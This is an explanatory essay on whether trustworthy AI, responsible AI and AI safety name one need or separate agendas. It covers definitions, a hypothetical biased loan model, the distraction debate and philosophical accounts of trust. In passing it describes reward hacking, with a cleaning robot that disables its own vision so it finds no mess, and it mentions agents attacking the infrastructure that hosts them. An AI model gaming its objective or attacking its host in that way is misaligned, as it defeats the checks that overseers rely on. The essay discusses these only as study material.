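# Trustworthy AI, responsible AI and AI safety: one need or separate agendas?

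## What the three terms mean and what is being asked

Trustworthy AI, responsible AI and AI safety are names for work on the harm that artificial intelligence can do and on how to make it deserve the reliance people place on it. Governments use the names in strategies, companies name teams after them, and universities and funders organise research around them. Each is an umbrella term that groups different activities and links them to a public concern. Their lists of aims look similar, and robustness, explainability, privacy and fairness appear often. A manager who has to satisfy all three might reasonably expect one well-run programme to cover them. Other people treat them as rival programmes, with their own experts, funding and ideas of what can go wrong.

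The names come from different places, and their origins explain a good deal of the confusion.

### AI safety

AI safety grew out of writing about machines that did not yet exist. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed the name "AI safety engineering" in 2011. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the worry behind much of the early work, that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and that a capable enough one might do so at humanity's expense.

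*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, moved the subject to ordinary machine learning. It covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In the first two, the designer writes down the wrong objective, so the robot may knock over a vase because that route is quicker (a side effect) or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). In the third, the designer has the right objective but cannot check it often enough. For example, the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. In the last two, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot may try out a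 wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues thought these problems could be discussed without invoking superintelligent agents, and that such scenarios tended to bring in needless speculation. They said they "strongly support" work on privacy, security and fairness, but set it aside as a different class of problem. The best-known early technical agenda for AI safety therefore had a limited scope from the start.

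The scope of AI safety has widened since 2016. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 list with a later survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which added the monitoring of systems in use and "systemic safety", meaning the safety of the wider setting, such as computer networks that AI makes easier to attack. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. That definition covers a study of biased algorithms as fully as a study of rogue machines. They concede that many people in the field use a narrower definition, limited to catastrophe from future systems. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and the term is currently used in both a narrow sense (loss of control and catastrophe)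 and a broad one (any harm at all).

### Responsible AI

Companies popularised the term "responsible AI". Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, date the label to 2017, when AI firms and large consultancies adopted it for research meant to bring their products closer to what society expected on fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture have since written their own responsible AI documents.

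A large academic literature on AI ethics already existed by then, so the firms could have said "ethical". Tollon and Vallor suggest one possible reason they chose "responsible" instead. Ethics is open-ended, and people who do it ask what justice is or how to live, questions a company may not want to raise. "Responsible" already sounds good, and a firm can take it to mean following the right process with the right tools, such as a checklist, an impact assessment or a fairness benchmark. This is a guess at motive, but it fits what the firms went on to publish.

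The word "responsible" has an older and more demanding meaning in European research policy. From about 2011, writers such as René von Schomberg developed "responsible research and innovation", the idea that society should steer new technology while scientists and firms are still making it, instead of dealing with the harm afterwards. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten defined it in 2013 as caring for the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". In practice, researchers are meant to anticipate effects, reflect on their own assumptions, include the people affected and change course in response. The European Union adopted the idea in Horizon 2020, its research funding programme launched in 2014. Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, in *Unravelling Responsible AI*, treat responsible AI as roughly this approach applied to one technology.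 The corporate version can fall short of that description, since a company can follow a checklist without involving the public at all.

Reyes-Cruz and colleagues examined twelve systematic reviews that dealt with responsible AI and found that five never explained what they meant by it. One of the fuller definitions they quote describes responsible AI as developing, deploying and using systems that benefit individuals, groups and society while keeping risks low, but almost any well-meant project would meet that description. It is more useful to keep the ordinary sense of "responsible" and define responsible AI as developing and using AI so that identifiable people and organisations answer for its effects. Neither the broad nor the narrow sense of AI safety includes that requirement.

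### Trustworthy AI

Trustworthy AI has the clearest origin of the three terms. The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Its 52 members came from technology companies, charities and universities. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so the group included at least one person from the part of AI safety concerned with catastrophe.

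The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and break this down into seven requirements, including safety and fairness. Robustness is included because a well-meant system can still cause accidental harm. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page, each of the three components is necessary and none is sufficient alone. In the United States, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF), also describes trustworthy AI through a list of characteristics. In both documents, trustworthy AI means AI that merits reliance because it has a listed set of properties.

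That definition depends on its list, so adding an item changes what counts as trustworthy AI. A system that met last year's list may fail this year's even if the system itself has not changed.

### The words on the lists

Five of the recurring words need definitions of their own, because they do not all describe the same kind of thing.

Safety, as a quality of a system, is narrower than AI safety as a field. NIST uses a definition from an international standard, under which a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more broadly, so that a safe system avoids unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions even when its designers are unsure about inputs, goals or conditions of use. It treats deliberate attacks as a matter of security. Under both definitions, safety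 depends on the setting as well as the system, as with the cleaning robot, whose habits were safe in the office.

People's experience of safety can differ from technical safety. In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele give the example of the full-body scanners that airports introduced in the 2000s. The scanners served the technical goal of keeping flights safe, but some passengers felt exposed.

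Robustness is also a property of a system. It is the ability to maintain performance when conditions change or someone attacks the system. NIST treats changed conditions under robustness and attacks mostly under "secure and resilient", whereas the European guidelines extend "robust" to include a system's social environment. Because these definitions differ, two organisations can both report that a model is robust after testing different things.

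Explainability is the degree to which people can be told how a system reached its output. It depends on the audience as well as the system, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient. As NIST distinguishes the terms, transparency lets people find out what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user.

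Governance is the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or a state directs AI, so it is a property of the organisation or state rather than of a model. The NIST AI RMF reflects this by applying its "govern" function to all stages of an organisation's risk management and leaving particular systems to its other functions. An auditor checks governance by looking at who signed what, who can stop a release, and whether anyone has ever stopped one.

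Coleman and colleagues use a 2004 definition by John D. Lee and Katrina A. See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trustworthiness is the quality that makes an agent deserve that attitude. A survey can measure trust but provides very little evidence of trustworthiness, because people may trust a bad system or distrust a good one.

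So in the list "safe, robust, explainable, well governed and trusted", the first three are properties of a system, the fourth is a feature of an institution, and the fifth is an attitude of the public. No single test could cover all five, which already makes it doubtful that one kind of specialist could deliver them.

### A test for one need

An operational need is a job that somebody can assign, carry out and check against evidence. An agenda is a set of goals with its own supporters, priorities, methods and funding. The three terms describe one operational need if the same people would satisfy all of them by doing the same tasks and producing the same evidence. They describe separate agendas if an organisation could fully meet one and still fail another.

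In a hypothetical case with made-up numbers, a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model approves 800 of every 1,000 men who would repay and 600 of every 1,000 women who would repay. The bank's engineers test it on older applications, on another region, on forms with missing fields, and against applicants who try to game it, and its results barely change. The documentation is complete, a named manager is responsible for the system, and every refused applicant receives an accurate account of the factors that counted against them.

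The model is robust and well documented, but unfair. Its robustness makes matters worse in one respect, because the gap between men and women also stays stable under all those tests. The explanations do not expose the gap either, because each refused woman learns about her own file, and the unfairness shows only when someone compares thousands of files. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the term, raises a closely related problem. When a system puts a user at a structural disadvantage, detecting it may depend on her pointing it out, and a safety regime designed around visible harm may never include a check for it.

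The bank has failed at trustworthy AI, since fairness is on both the European and the American list, and NIST gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as an example of an undesirable result. It has also failed at AI safety in the broad sense, because wrongful refusals are a harm, but not in the narrow sense, because nobody has lost control of the system. Whether it has failed at responsible AI depends on the definition. A bank that takes the term to mean sound process, with a named owner and full records, will think it has done well, but it has failed by the standards of Microsoft, Google and Meta, which all include fairness in their responsible AI principles.

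The answer therefore depends on how one defines safety and responsibility, and much of the dispute over merging the labels is about which definitions to use. The test also has to be applied in both directions, because two agendas are fully separate only if each can succeed without the other. If safety is one requirement of trustworthy AI, an organisation can achieve safety without achieving trustworthiness but, under the same definition of safety, cannot do the reverse. In that case, safety is part of trustworthiness.

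Suppose the bank repairs the gap, keeps its records and explanations in order, and uses the model to sell loans that ruin the people who take them. The model could then have every technical property on the list while the firm was responsible for serious harm. Tollon and Vallor quote a warning that a system can be "transparent, fair and accountable" and still operate in an ethically questionable domain. Conversely, a firm might promptly admit every failure and compensate everyone hurt by a model that keeps breaking down.

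A constructed case proves only that a system can meet one aim without meeting the other. This might seldom happen in practice, or one team might handle both aims with little extra work. The bank's engineers could add approval rates by sex to their test report in an afternoon, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap is tolerable or which measure to use. NIST says that analysis can reveal trade-offs and show how large they are, but that how to settle them depends on the values at stake. Whether "the same people" can do the work therefore depends partly on who has the right to make these decisions.

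Arguments about the labels often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the words are synonyms, which a reader can settle by looking at how people use them. The second is whether the work overlaps, which requires looking at tasks, tests and who collaborates with whom. The third is whether the goals agree, which becomes clear when resources are short or two aims conflict. Two of the reviews that Reyes-Cruz and colleagues collected mix these questions. One states that some of the terms largely mean the same thing, the other that the terms differ in nuance but share a common goal. Both could be cited for merging the labels, but the first claim is about words and the second is about purposes, and neither shows whether the same staff could do the work.

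The answers diverge in research on explaining models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some researchers study a model's inner workings to predict and steer its behaviour, and so prevent harm. Others produce explanations for a person whom a decision has already harmed, so that she can understand it and perhaps contest it. Both groups may well study the same model. But a perfect explanation of one decision might not improve the next, and research that succeeds in preventing harm might still give the woman whom the bank refused nothing to use in her appeal.

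## Arguments for one concept and for several

Researchers who study the same model for different purposes could still share a department, a name and a budget. Whether they should is partly a question about concepts and partly one about money and influence, and people on both sides tend to mix the two.

### The case for one concept

The most practical argument for one concept is that a system is released as a whole. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model cannot switch on the accurate part and hold back the unfair part, so somebody has to weigh all the evidence together. If separate teams audit the model for safety, security and fairness, each will probably ask the same engineers for the same records, and each may approve a model that nobody would approve after reading all three reports.

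This argument needs the premise that strength in one property cannot make up for weakness in another, which the computer scientists Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff supply in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. A solid building is open to burglars if it has no locks, and a fortified one is dangerous to the people inside if its wiring is faulty. They want firms to manage safety and security risks in a single framework, with mixed teams and with monitoring and red-teaming (staged attempts to make a system fail) that cover both.

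But a single decision can draw on several kinds of expert. Someone buying a house hires a surveyor and a lawyer, reads both reports and then decides. Duplicated paperwork is a real drawback, though a shared file of test records would remove much of it without changing any definitions. Lin, Sun and Shroff would presumably accept this, since they want both a unified process and sharply separate definitions. They give no estimate of how much work a joint review would save.

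Shared tools are another reason to merge the two fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) pair interpretability (from safety) with transparency (from ethics), both of which deal with models whose workings nobody can read directly. They also pair scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, with accountability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, which is that its training text contained such material. A team that learns to filter out one has therefore probably learned a good deal about filtering out the other.

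Oversight and accountability only partly overlap. In debate, a well-known oversight method, a system defends its answer against a challenger, often a copy of itself, and a human who could not have judged the answer directly decides who won. This might help a hospital catch a bad diagnosis, but it would not settle who legally owes compensation to a patient harmed by one.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make the fullest case for a single broad concept of AI safety. They ask which concept would be best to have, and judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's central research belongs together and whether using it would reduce harm. A definition limited to catastrophe does badly on the first test. Researchers do most technical safety work on existing models, and methods such as adversarial testing or tuning a model on human preferences have no special tie to catastrophe. The narrow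 definition would therefore exclude much of what everyone already counts as AI safety.

They imagine three versions of the research community and compare how much harm each would prevent. In the first, funders choose projects, and governments choose advisers, purely by how much harm they would help prevent. In the second, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the third, only engineering methods count. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out useful projects before anyone has compared them. They therefore recommend that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that the same conferences accept both kinds of paper, and that safety funders consider work that never mentions existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final).

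An obvious worry is that work on preventing catastrophe would lose funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still be funded wherever it prevented more harm than the alternatives. But they suspect that it would not prevent more harm, which will not reassure readers who think extinction is a real possibility.

A bigger problem with the thought experiment is that it assumes the community correctly ranks projects by harm prevented, which guarantees that it prevents the most harm. Actual grant committees have to guess. Suppose one grant would spare 1,000 people a wrongful loan refusal next year, and another would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million. The second grant would save 1,000 lives on average, which makes it look far better. But nobody can check the one-in-a-million estimate, and if the true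 figure is a thousand times smaller, the grant would save one life on average. A committee that reviews both applications has to compare them, but the comparison is no easier than it would be for separate committees.

They acknowledge that their broad concept of AI safety has limits. Questions about who holds power over AI and whether that power is legitimate are not only about preventing harm, and neither is justice for people whom a system has already hurt. So even the broadest version of AI safety would not cover all of responsible AI.

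Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, use a review of the research literature to argue for a broad concept of AI safety. In their view, tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt forecasts of existential risk against safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on malevolent or superintelligent AI. They conclude that AI safety continues the kind of work engineers have long done on aircraft and medicines, and that presenting it this way could attract more people and funding.

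The review's search method explains some of this result. It covered papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, so the results were bound to include many papers on robustness. The search ended in November 2023 and, as the review acknowledges, left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. The review is good evidence that a great deal of safety-relevant research has nothing to do with extinction, but weaker evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers do. The effect on funding could also be the opposite of the one predicted, since a donor who gives because of extinction risk might give less to a field that mostly studies noisy data.

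### Political strength, and agreement without shared reasons

Some people who would keep the concepts as they are still want the camps to stop quarrelling in public. When Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas wrote *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix was coordinating the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and Maas worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They argue that AI policy can still be shaped but will become harder to change as habits and interests settle. If researchers worried about present harms compete for attention with those worried about later ones, policymakers may start to treat them all as lobbyists.

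Stix and Maas draw their evidence from three older technologies. In nanotechnology, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas think its members missed a chance to push together for responsible development. In genetics, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. In arms control, a group of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet scientists. Their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

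Three hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule, and Stix and Maas say only that division "may have" hurt nanotechnology. The arms control case also supports agreement on a particular policy, which is narrower than a merger, because those scientists did not need a common name for their field or a common theory of what was wrong with the missiles.

Stix and Maas propose something close to that. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and set aside their reasons for doing it. Such an agreement suits situations where people share an urgent practical problem but seem unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon, or have no time to argue it through. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

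Two groups can support the same rules against AI-generated disinformation without agreeing about superintelligence. One wants the rules because disinformation harms public debate today, and the other because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle more powerful AI badly. Stix and Maas suggest similar agreements on military AI, on norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and on limits to technologies that steer what people believe.

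Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have drawbacks. The agreements are brittle, because parties who never compared reasons cannot tell when the other side will walk away. They can also end a useful argument too early, since two groups that quickly agree on one policy might have found a better one if they had kept talking. And they can produce a statement too vague to serve as a policy. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests with the principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which anyone can sign without committing to anything specific. Umbrella terms are especially prone to this problem, since almost everyone can endorse "trustworthy AI" while meaning different things by it.

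Stix and Maas defend cooperation between separate agendas, one policy at a time. They say that the communities need not fully merge and that variety is generally good for a science, so their proposal is not an argument for merging the labels.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each camp's own concerns give it reason to read the other's work. Research directions and policies chosen now could affect long-term outcomes, so those who worry about the distant future should care about them. Those who work on privacy or bias could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubt that the division into two camps describes the real differences well. As Stix and Maas summarise their view, people differ over how capable the systems in question are, what impacts matter,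 and how certain and extreme those impacts are, and each of these is a matter of degree. Someone who worries mainly about extreme harm from existing systems, for instance, would fit neither camp. This makes cooperation look easier, but merging "the two sides" would mean combining more than two positions.

### The case for several

Lin, Sun and Shroff base their separate definitions on the difference between accidents and attacks, which they illustrate with an example. Alice sends Bob a message, *m*, which noise on the line may garble. So that Bob can detect this, she also sends a short check value computed from the message, *S* = CRC(*m*). Bob recomputes the value from the message he receives and compares it with *S*. If the two differ, something went wrong in transit.

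A much simpler check than a real CRC shows the weakness. Suppose the check value is the last digit of the sum of the message's digits. Alice sends 352, whose digits add up to 10, so the check value is 0. If noise turns the message into 357, Bob gets a sum of 15 and a check value of 5, and he notices the mismatch. But if an attacker, Eve, changes the message to 957, whose digits add up to 21, she can replace the check value with 1, and Bob notices nothing. A better formula does not help, because Eve can compute any formula that Alice and Bob use openly. They need a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that Eve does not have.

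A system can handle accidents very well and have almost no protection against deliberate attacks. Preparing a self-driving car for sudden downpours takes different skills from defending it against a fake GPS signal. Lin, Sun and Shroff think clearer terms would help researchers choose methods and regulators write rules that fit the risk.

Lin, Sun and Shroff also describe how safety and security overlap. A hacker who takes over a car and crashes it causes both a security breach and a safety failure, and a chatbot with poorly designed goals is easier for an attacker to manipulate. More importantly, trustworthy AI and AI safety each cover both accidents and attacks. NIST lists safety and security among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Lin, Sun and Shroff note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. Their distinction is therefore a strong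 reason to hire two kinds of specialist but a weak one for keeping trustworthy AI and AI safety apart.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, raised a different objection to the phrase "AI safety" during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, Ng (2025) compares the phrase to "laptop safety". People can do good or terrible things with a laptop, but nobody thinks laptops are safe or unsafe in themselves. Ng holds that AI is also a general-purpose technology, so the harm lies in applications such as non-consensual deepfake pornography or unsafe medical diagnoses. In his view, "AI safety" wrongly treats the technology as the source of harm, while "responsible AI" puts the duty on the people who build and use the applications.

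Ng concedes that some things are unsafe by construction, such as an aeroplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. The argument therefore depends on whether AI is more like a laptop or an aeroplane, and for current systems the laptop is a poor fit. The bomb-making instructions in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example get into a model during training, before anyone has chosen an application, and they remain a problem for every product built on that model unless someone deals with them. Agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, fit even less well, because people may have to plan for agents attacking the infrastructure that hosts them, which has not been necessary with laptops. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, lists the study of such attacks among its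 ten most cost-effective priorities.

Still, Ng is right that how a model is built only partly determines whether it causes harm. When the bank used a sound model to sell ruinous loans, the problem was in the application, and more work on the model would not have fixed it.

Ng also wants to shift attention away from "science-fiction" fears. In the letter, Ng blames the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for slowing European AI development by spending time on such fears, and predicts that the new term will speed up AI's benefits. The letter gives no evidence for the slowdown. A reader could accept the laptop comparison and reject this argument, or the reverse.

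Another argument for separate terms, made by Lin, Sun and Shroff, is that a clear distinction would help funding agencies and foundations decide how much to spend on each kind of risk. Without one, a foundation that spends £10 million a year on "AI safety" could, for example, spend £9 million on biased and abusive outputs and £1 million on loss of control one year, then reverse the split the next. Its total would stay the same, so a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know that funding for work on biased and abusive outputs had fallen from £9 million to £1 million.

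If a broad label hides a neglected risk, publishing spending by type of harm would fix the problem just as well as adopting new terms. Narrow labels can conceal things too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if "safety" means only future catastrophe, AI developers can talk about safety at length while resisting effective regulation.

### The dispute over priorities

Much of this reflects an older dispute about which harms deserve attention. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and responds to, told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House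 of Lords also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they press for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now.

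Risto Uuk and his co-authors find the causal claims poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics, politicians and civil society figures. These criticisms are fair, but they show only that nobody has demonstrated an effect, not that none exists. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, so the paper does not come from a neutral source.

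The article on the Global Digital Compact argues that wealthy parties in the global North use the existential framing in a way that draws capital into the digital economy while poorer countries bear the costs. These replies do not answer that version of the charge. More total investment would not resolve it, because the complaint is about who bears the costs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern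 about present harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe. In one experiment, those who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted *p* = 0.051). A larger follow-up found no such drop.

That is good evidence about what people worry about just after reading the news. The critics, however, are mostly talking about research funds, talented staff and politicians' time. Although a person can easily worry about two things at once, a parliament with time for one AI bill this year has to choose what goes into it. No survey of newspaper readers can show what the parliament would otherwise have chosen.

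It is also unclear whether the distraction argument favors one label or several. Many who make it want more distance from the people who talk about extinction, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who share some of the worry, conclude that the fields should merge so that catastrophe no longer gets priority by default. Either approach could backfire, because every grant to one side of a shared budget visibly leaves less for the other, while separate budgets let the side with richer funders grow faster.

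Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the engineering side, which they call the scoping argument. An engineer who wants to change a model needs a target to train towards or test against. Calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often come without one, so the engineer cannot act on them, even if they are right.

The lending example suggests that this is only partly true. Once someone chooses to compare approval rates among applicants who would repay, a gap between 800 and 600 approvals per 1,000 is as exact as any robustness score. The choice of measure and of a tolerable gap remains vague, but that choice was never the engineers' to make. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety researchers usually assume that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure it. Someone has to establish both first, and ethicists do much of that work. Some of their demands are also meant for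 people other than engineers. Critics who say the bank should compensate the women it refused, for example, are addressing its board or a court.

Vague terms appear in AI safety as well as in ethics. Gekker and colleagues point out that "alignment", a central term in AI safety, can mean that a system follows a particular user's wishes or that it respects the values of society. An engineer would build quite different systems for each meaning.

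Roytburg and Miller call the two programmes complementary. In their view, a system is not really safe unless it also treats people justly, and it cannot do that unless it is robust and under control. The first claim holds only if injustice counts as a kind of unsafety, which people who prefer the narrow definition of safety deny.

### Separate terms in a shared vocabulary

One compromise would be to keep the separate terms and agree on what each one means. Theo Lynn, a professor of digital business, proposes this in DCU Business School's *Is it time for a unified approach to trust and AI?*, which assigns ethics and governance to responsible AI, technical reliability to trustworthy AI, and the user's state of mind to trust in AI. But as Lynn recognises, the European guidelines include ethics in trustworthy AI, so adopting this division would mean rejecting the best-known official definition.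 Even Lynn's article slips once, writing "Responsible AI" in its section on trustworthy AI where it plainly means "trustworthy AI".

Gekker and colleagues, who include researchers from the security company Irregular and the think tank RAND, recommend a standard taxonomy that would define "AI security" and relate it to safety, trustworthiness, control, alignment, robustness and reliability. They suggest a living glossary that records competing definitions, surveys of how people use the terms, and workshops that bring together researchers from machine-learning security, AI safety, alignment, trustworthy AI and AI ethics. They also want someone to test whether the new definitions improve understanding, which glossary writers often don't do.

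They warn that standardising too early could suppress useful differences in approach. They also separate disagreements that a clearer definition would settle from those that reflect different assumptions or goals, which a glossary should record without trying to resolve. This sensible limit makes the proposal much more modest than a merger.

How much do experts want this? The agenda's authors asked a workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society to rate possible projects for importance. They converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a top mark counts ten times as much as the next one down, and then calculated

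cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness, scoring 0.51. Its importance score was 15.20, against 46.89 for the top item, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 30 for the taxonomy and about 260 for the deterrence strategy. The taxonomy therefore made the list because it looked cheap or because few others were working on it, not because the experts thought it especially important.

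Even the average of 15.20 could depend heavily on one expert's rating. One set of ratings that fits the published average and spread is ten experts giving one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the 5 had been a 4, the average would have fallen to 6.2. The experts also work on or around AI security, and fairness researchers might have given quite different ratings. Irregular disclosed that it sells services that several of the recommendations would promote, although a glossary is a less obvious source of income than, for example, new auditing requirements.

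Shared definitions could settle only a few of the arguments between those who want to merge the agendas and those who want to keep them separate. Ng's complaint is partly about words, as is the question of whether deliberate misuse counts as a safety problem. A definition of AI safety that explicitly covered applications would answer some of Ng's complaint. The arguments about joint audits and shared tools concern how to organise work, and a company could test them by running one joint audit and counting the hours. The claims about political weakness, distraction and hidden funding gaps concern money, staff and policymakers' attention, and would remain even if everyone agreed on terms. Settling the scoping argument requires someone with the authority to choose a measure.

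These categories overlap, though. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say they care about the boundary of AI safety not for the sake of terminology but because it affects what researchers read, who works with whom and which experts take part in political discussions. If they are right, no standard glossary definition of "AI safety" would be neutral, because whoever wrote it would also be helping to decide whom governments consult.

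## Whether trust belongs on the same list as safety and robustness

Trust would be hard to merge with the other items even if everyone defined the terms the same way, because engineers cannot build it into a model. If a model is fragile, its developers can retrain it and run the tests again. But users decide whether to trust the model, and their reasons may have nothing to do with how well it works.

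Greater robustness is nearly always an improvement, but greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Suppose a company scores its chatbot out of 100 for robustness, fairness and trust, and reports the average. It then makes the chatbot sound warmer and more confident, and the trust score rises from 60 to 90. The average goes up by ten points, although the answers are no better.

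### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trust from reliance with the example of a shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers may have to keep shopping there, and may rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will while accepting that they could do harm. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they relied on his habits rather than his good will.

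People can do harm by trusting someone untrustworthy or by distrusting something that deserves their trust. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the examples of professional investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and of parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was riskier than measles. O'Neill thinks trust benefits the people who give it only if they place it well, which requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. Such evidence is harder to get than survey answers about trust, partly because people who are untrustworthy have to hide it.

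Whether people trust a system is separate from whether it deserves their trust, so there are four possible combinations. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews research that gives examples of three. In a Japanese study, people trusted government chatbots more on sorting waste than on parental support. A waste-sorting chatbot probably has residents' trust and, since the task is easy to program, probably deserves it. Other experiments found "algorithm aversion", in which people prefer a human's opinion even when an algorithm's is more accurate, although one later study found the opposite. People did not trust a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, and its critics thought it did not deserve trust. Its operators shut it down after widespread criticism. An example of the fourth combination,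 undeserved trust, would be an AI search engine whose users believe its answers because it cites sources that do not exist.

More trust would help only with the accurate algorithm that people avoid. With the search engine it would do harm.

### The category-mistake objection

Some philosophers think that nobody can properly trust an AI system. The European expert group conceded that people do not usually call machines trustworthy, but wanted to apply the word to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that applying it to the technology is a category mistake, which means giving one kind of thing a quality that only another kind can have.

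Ryan compares three accounts of trust. All three require the person who trusts to have confidence in the other party, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan accepts that these conditions can hold for AI. The affective account, which is close to Baier's, also requires the other party to act out of good will. The normative account requires it to have an obligation and be open to blame for breaking it. Ryan thinks current AI meets neither requirement, because it cannot care that someone is counting on it and nobody can hold it morally responsible.

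That leaves the rational account, in which trust is just a prediction that the other party will do what the truster wants. AI can satisfy this account, but Ryan says it describes reliance, not trust. He borrows an example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but it would be odd to say they trust him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine, where patients may have to rely on AI systems that cannot be trustworthy.

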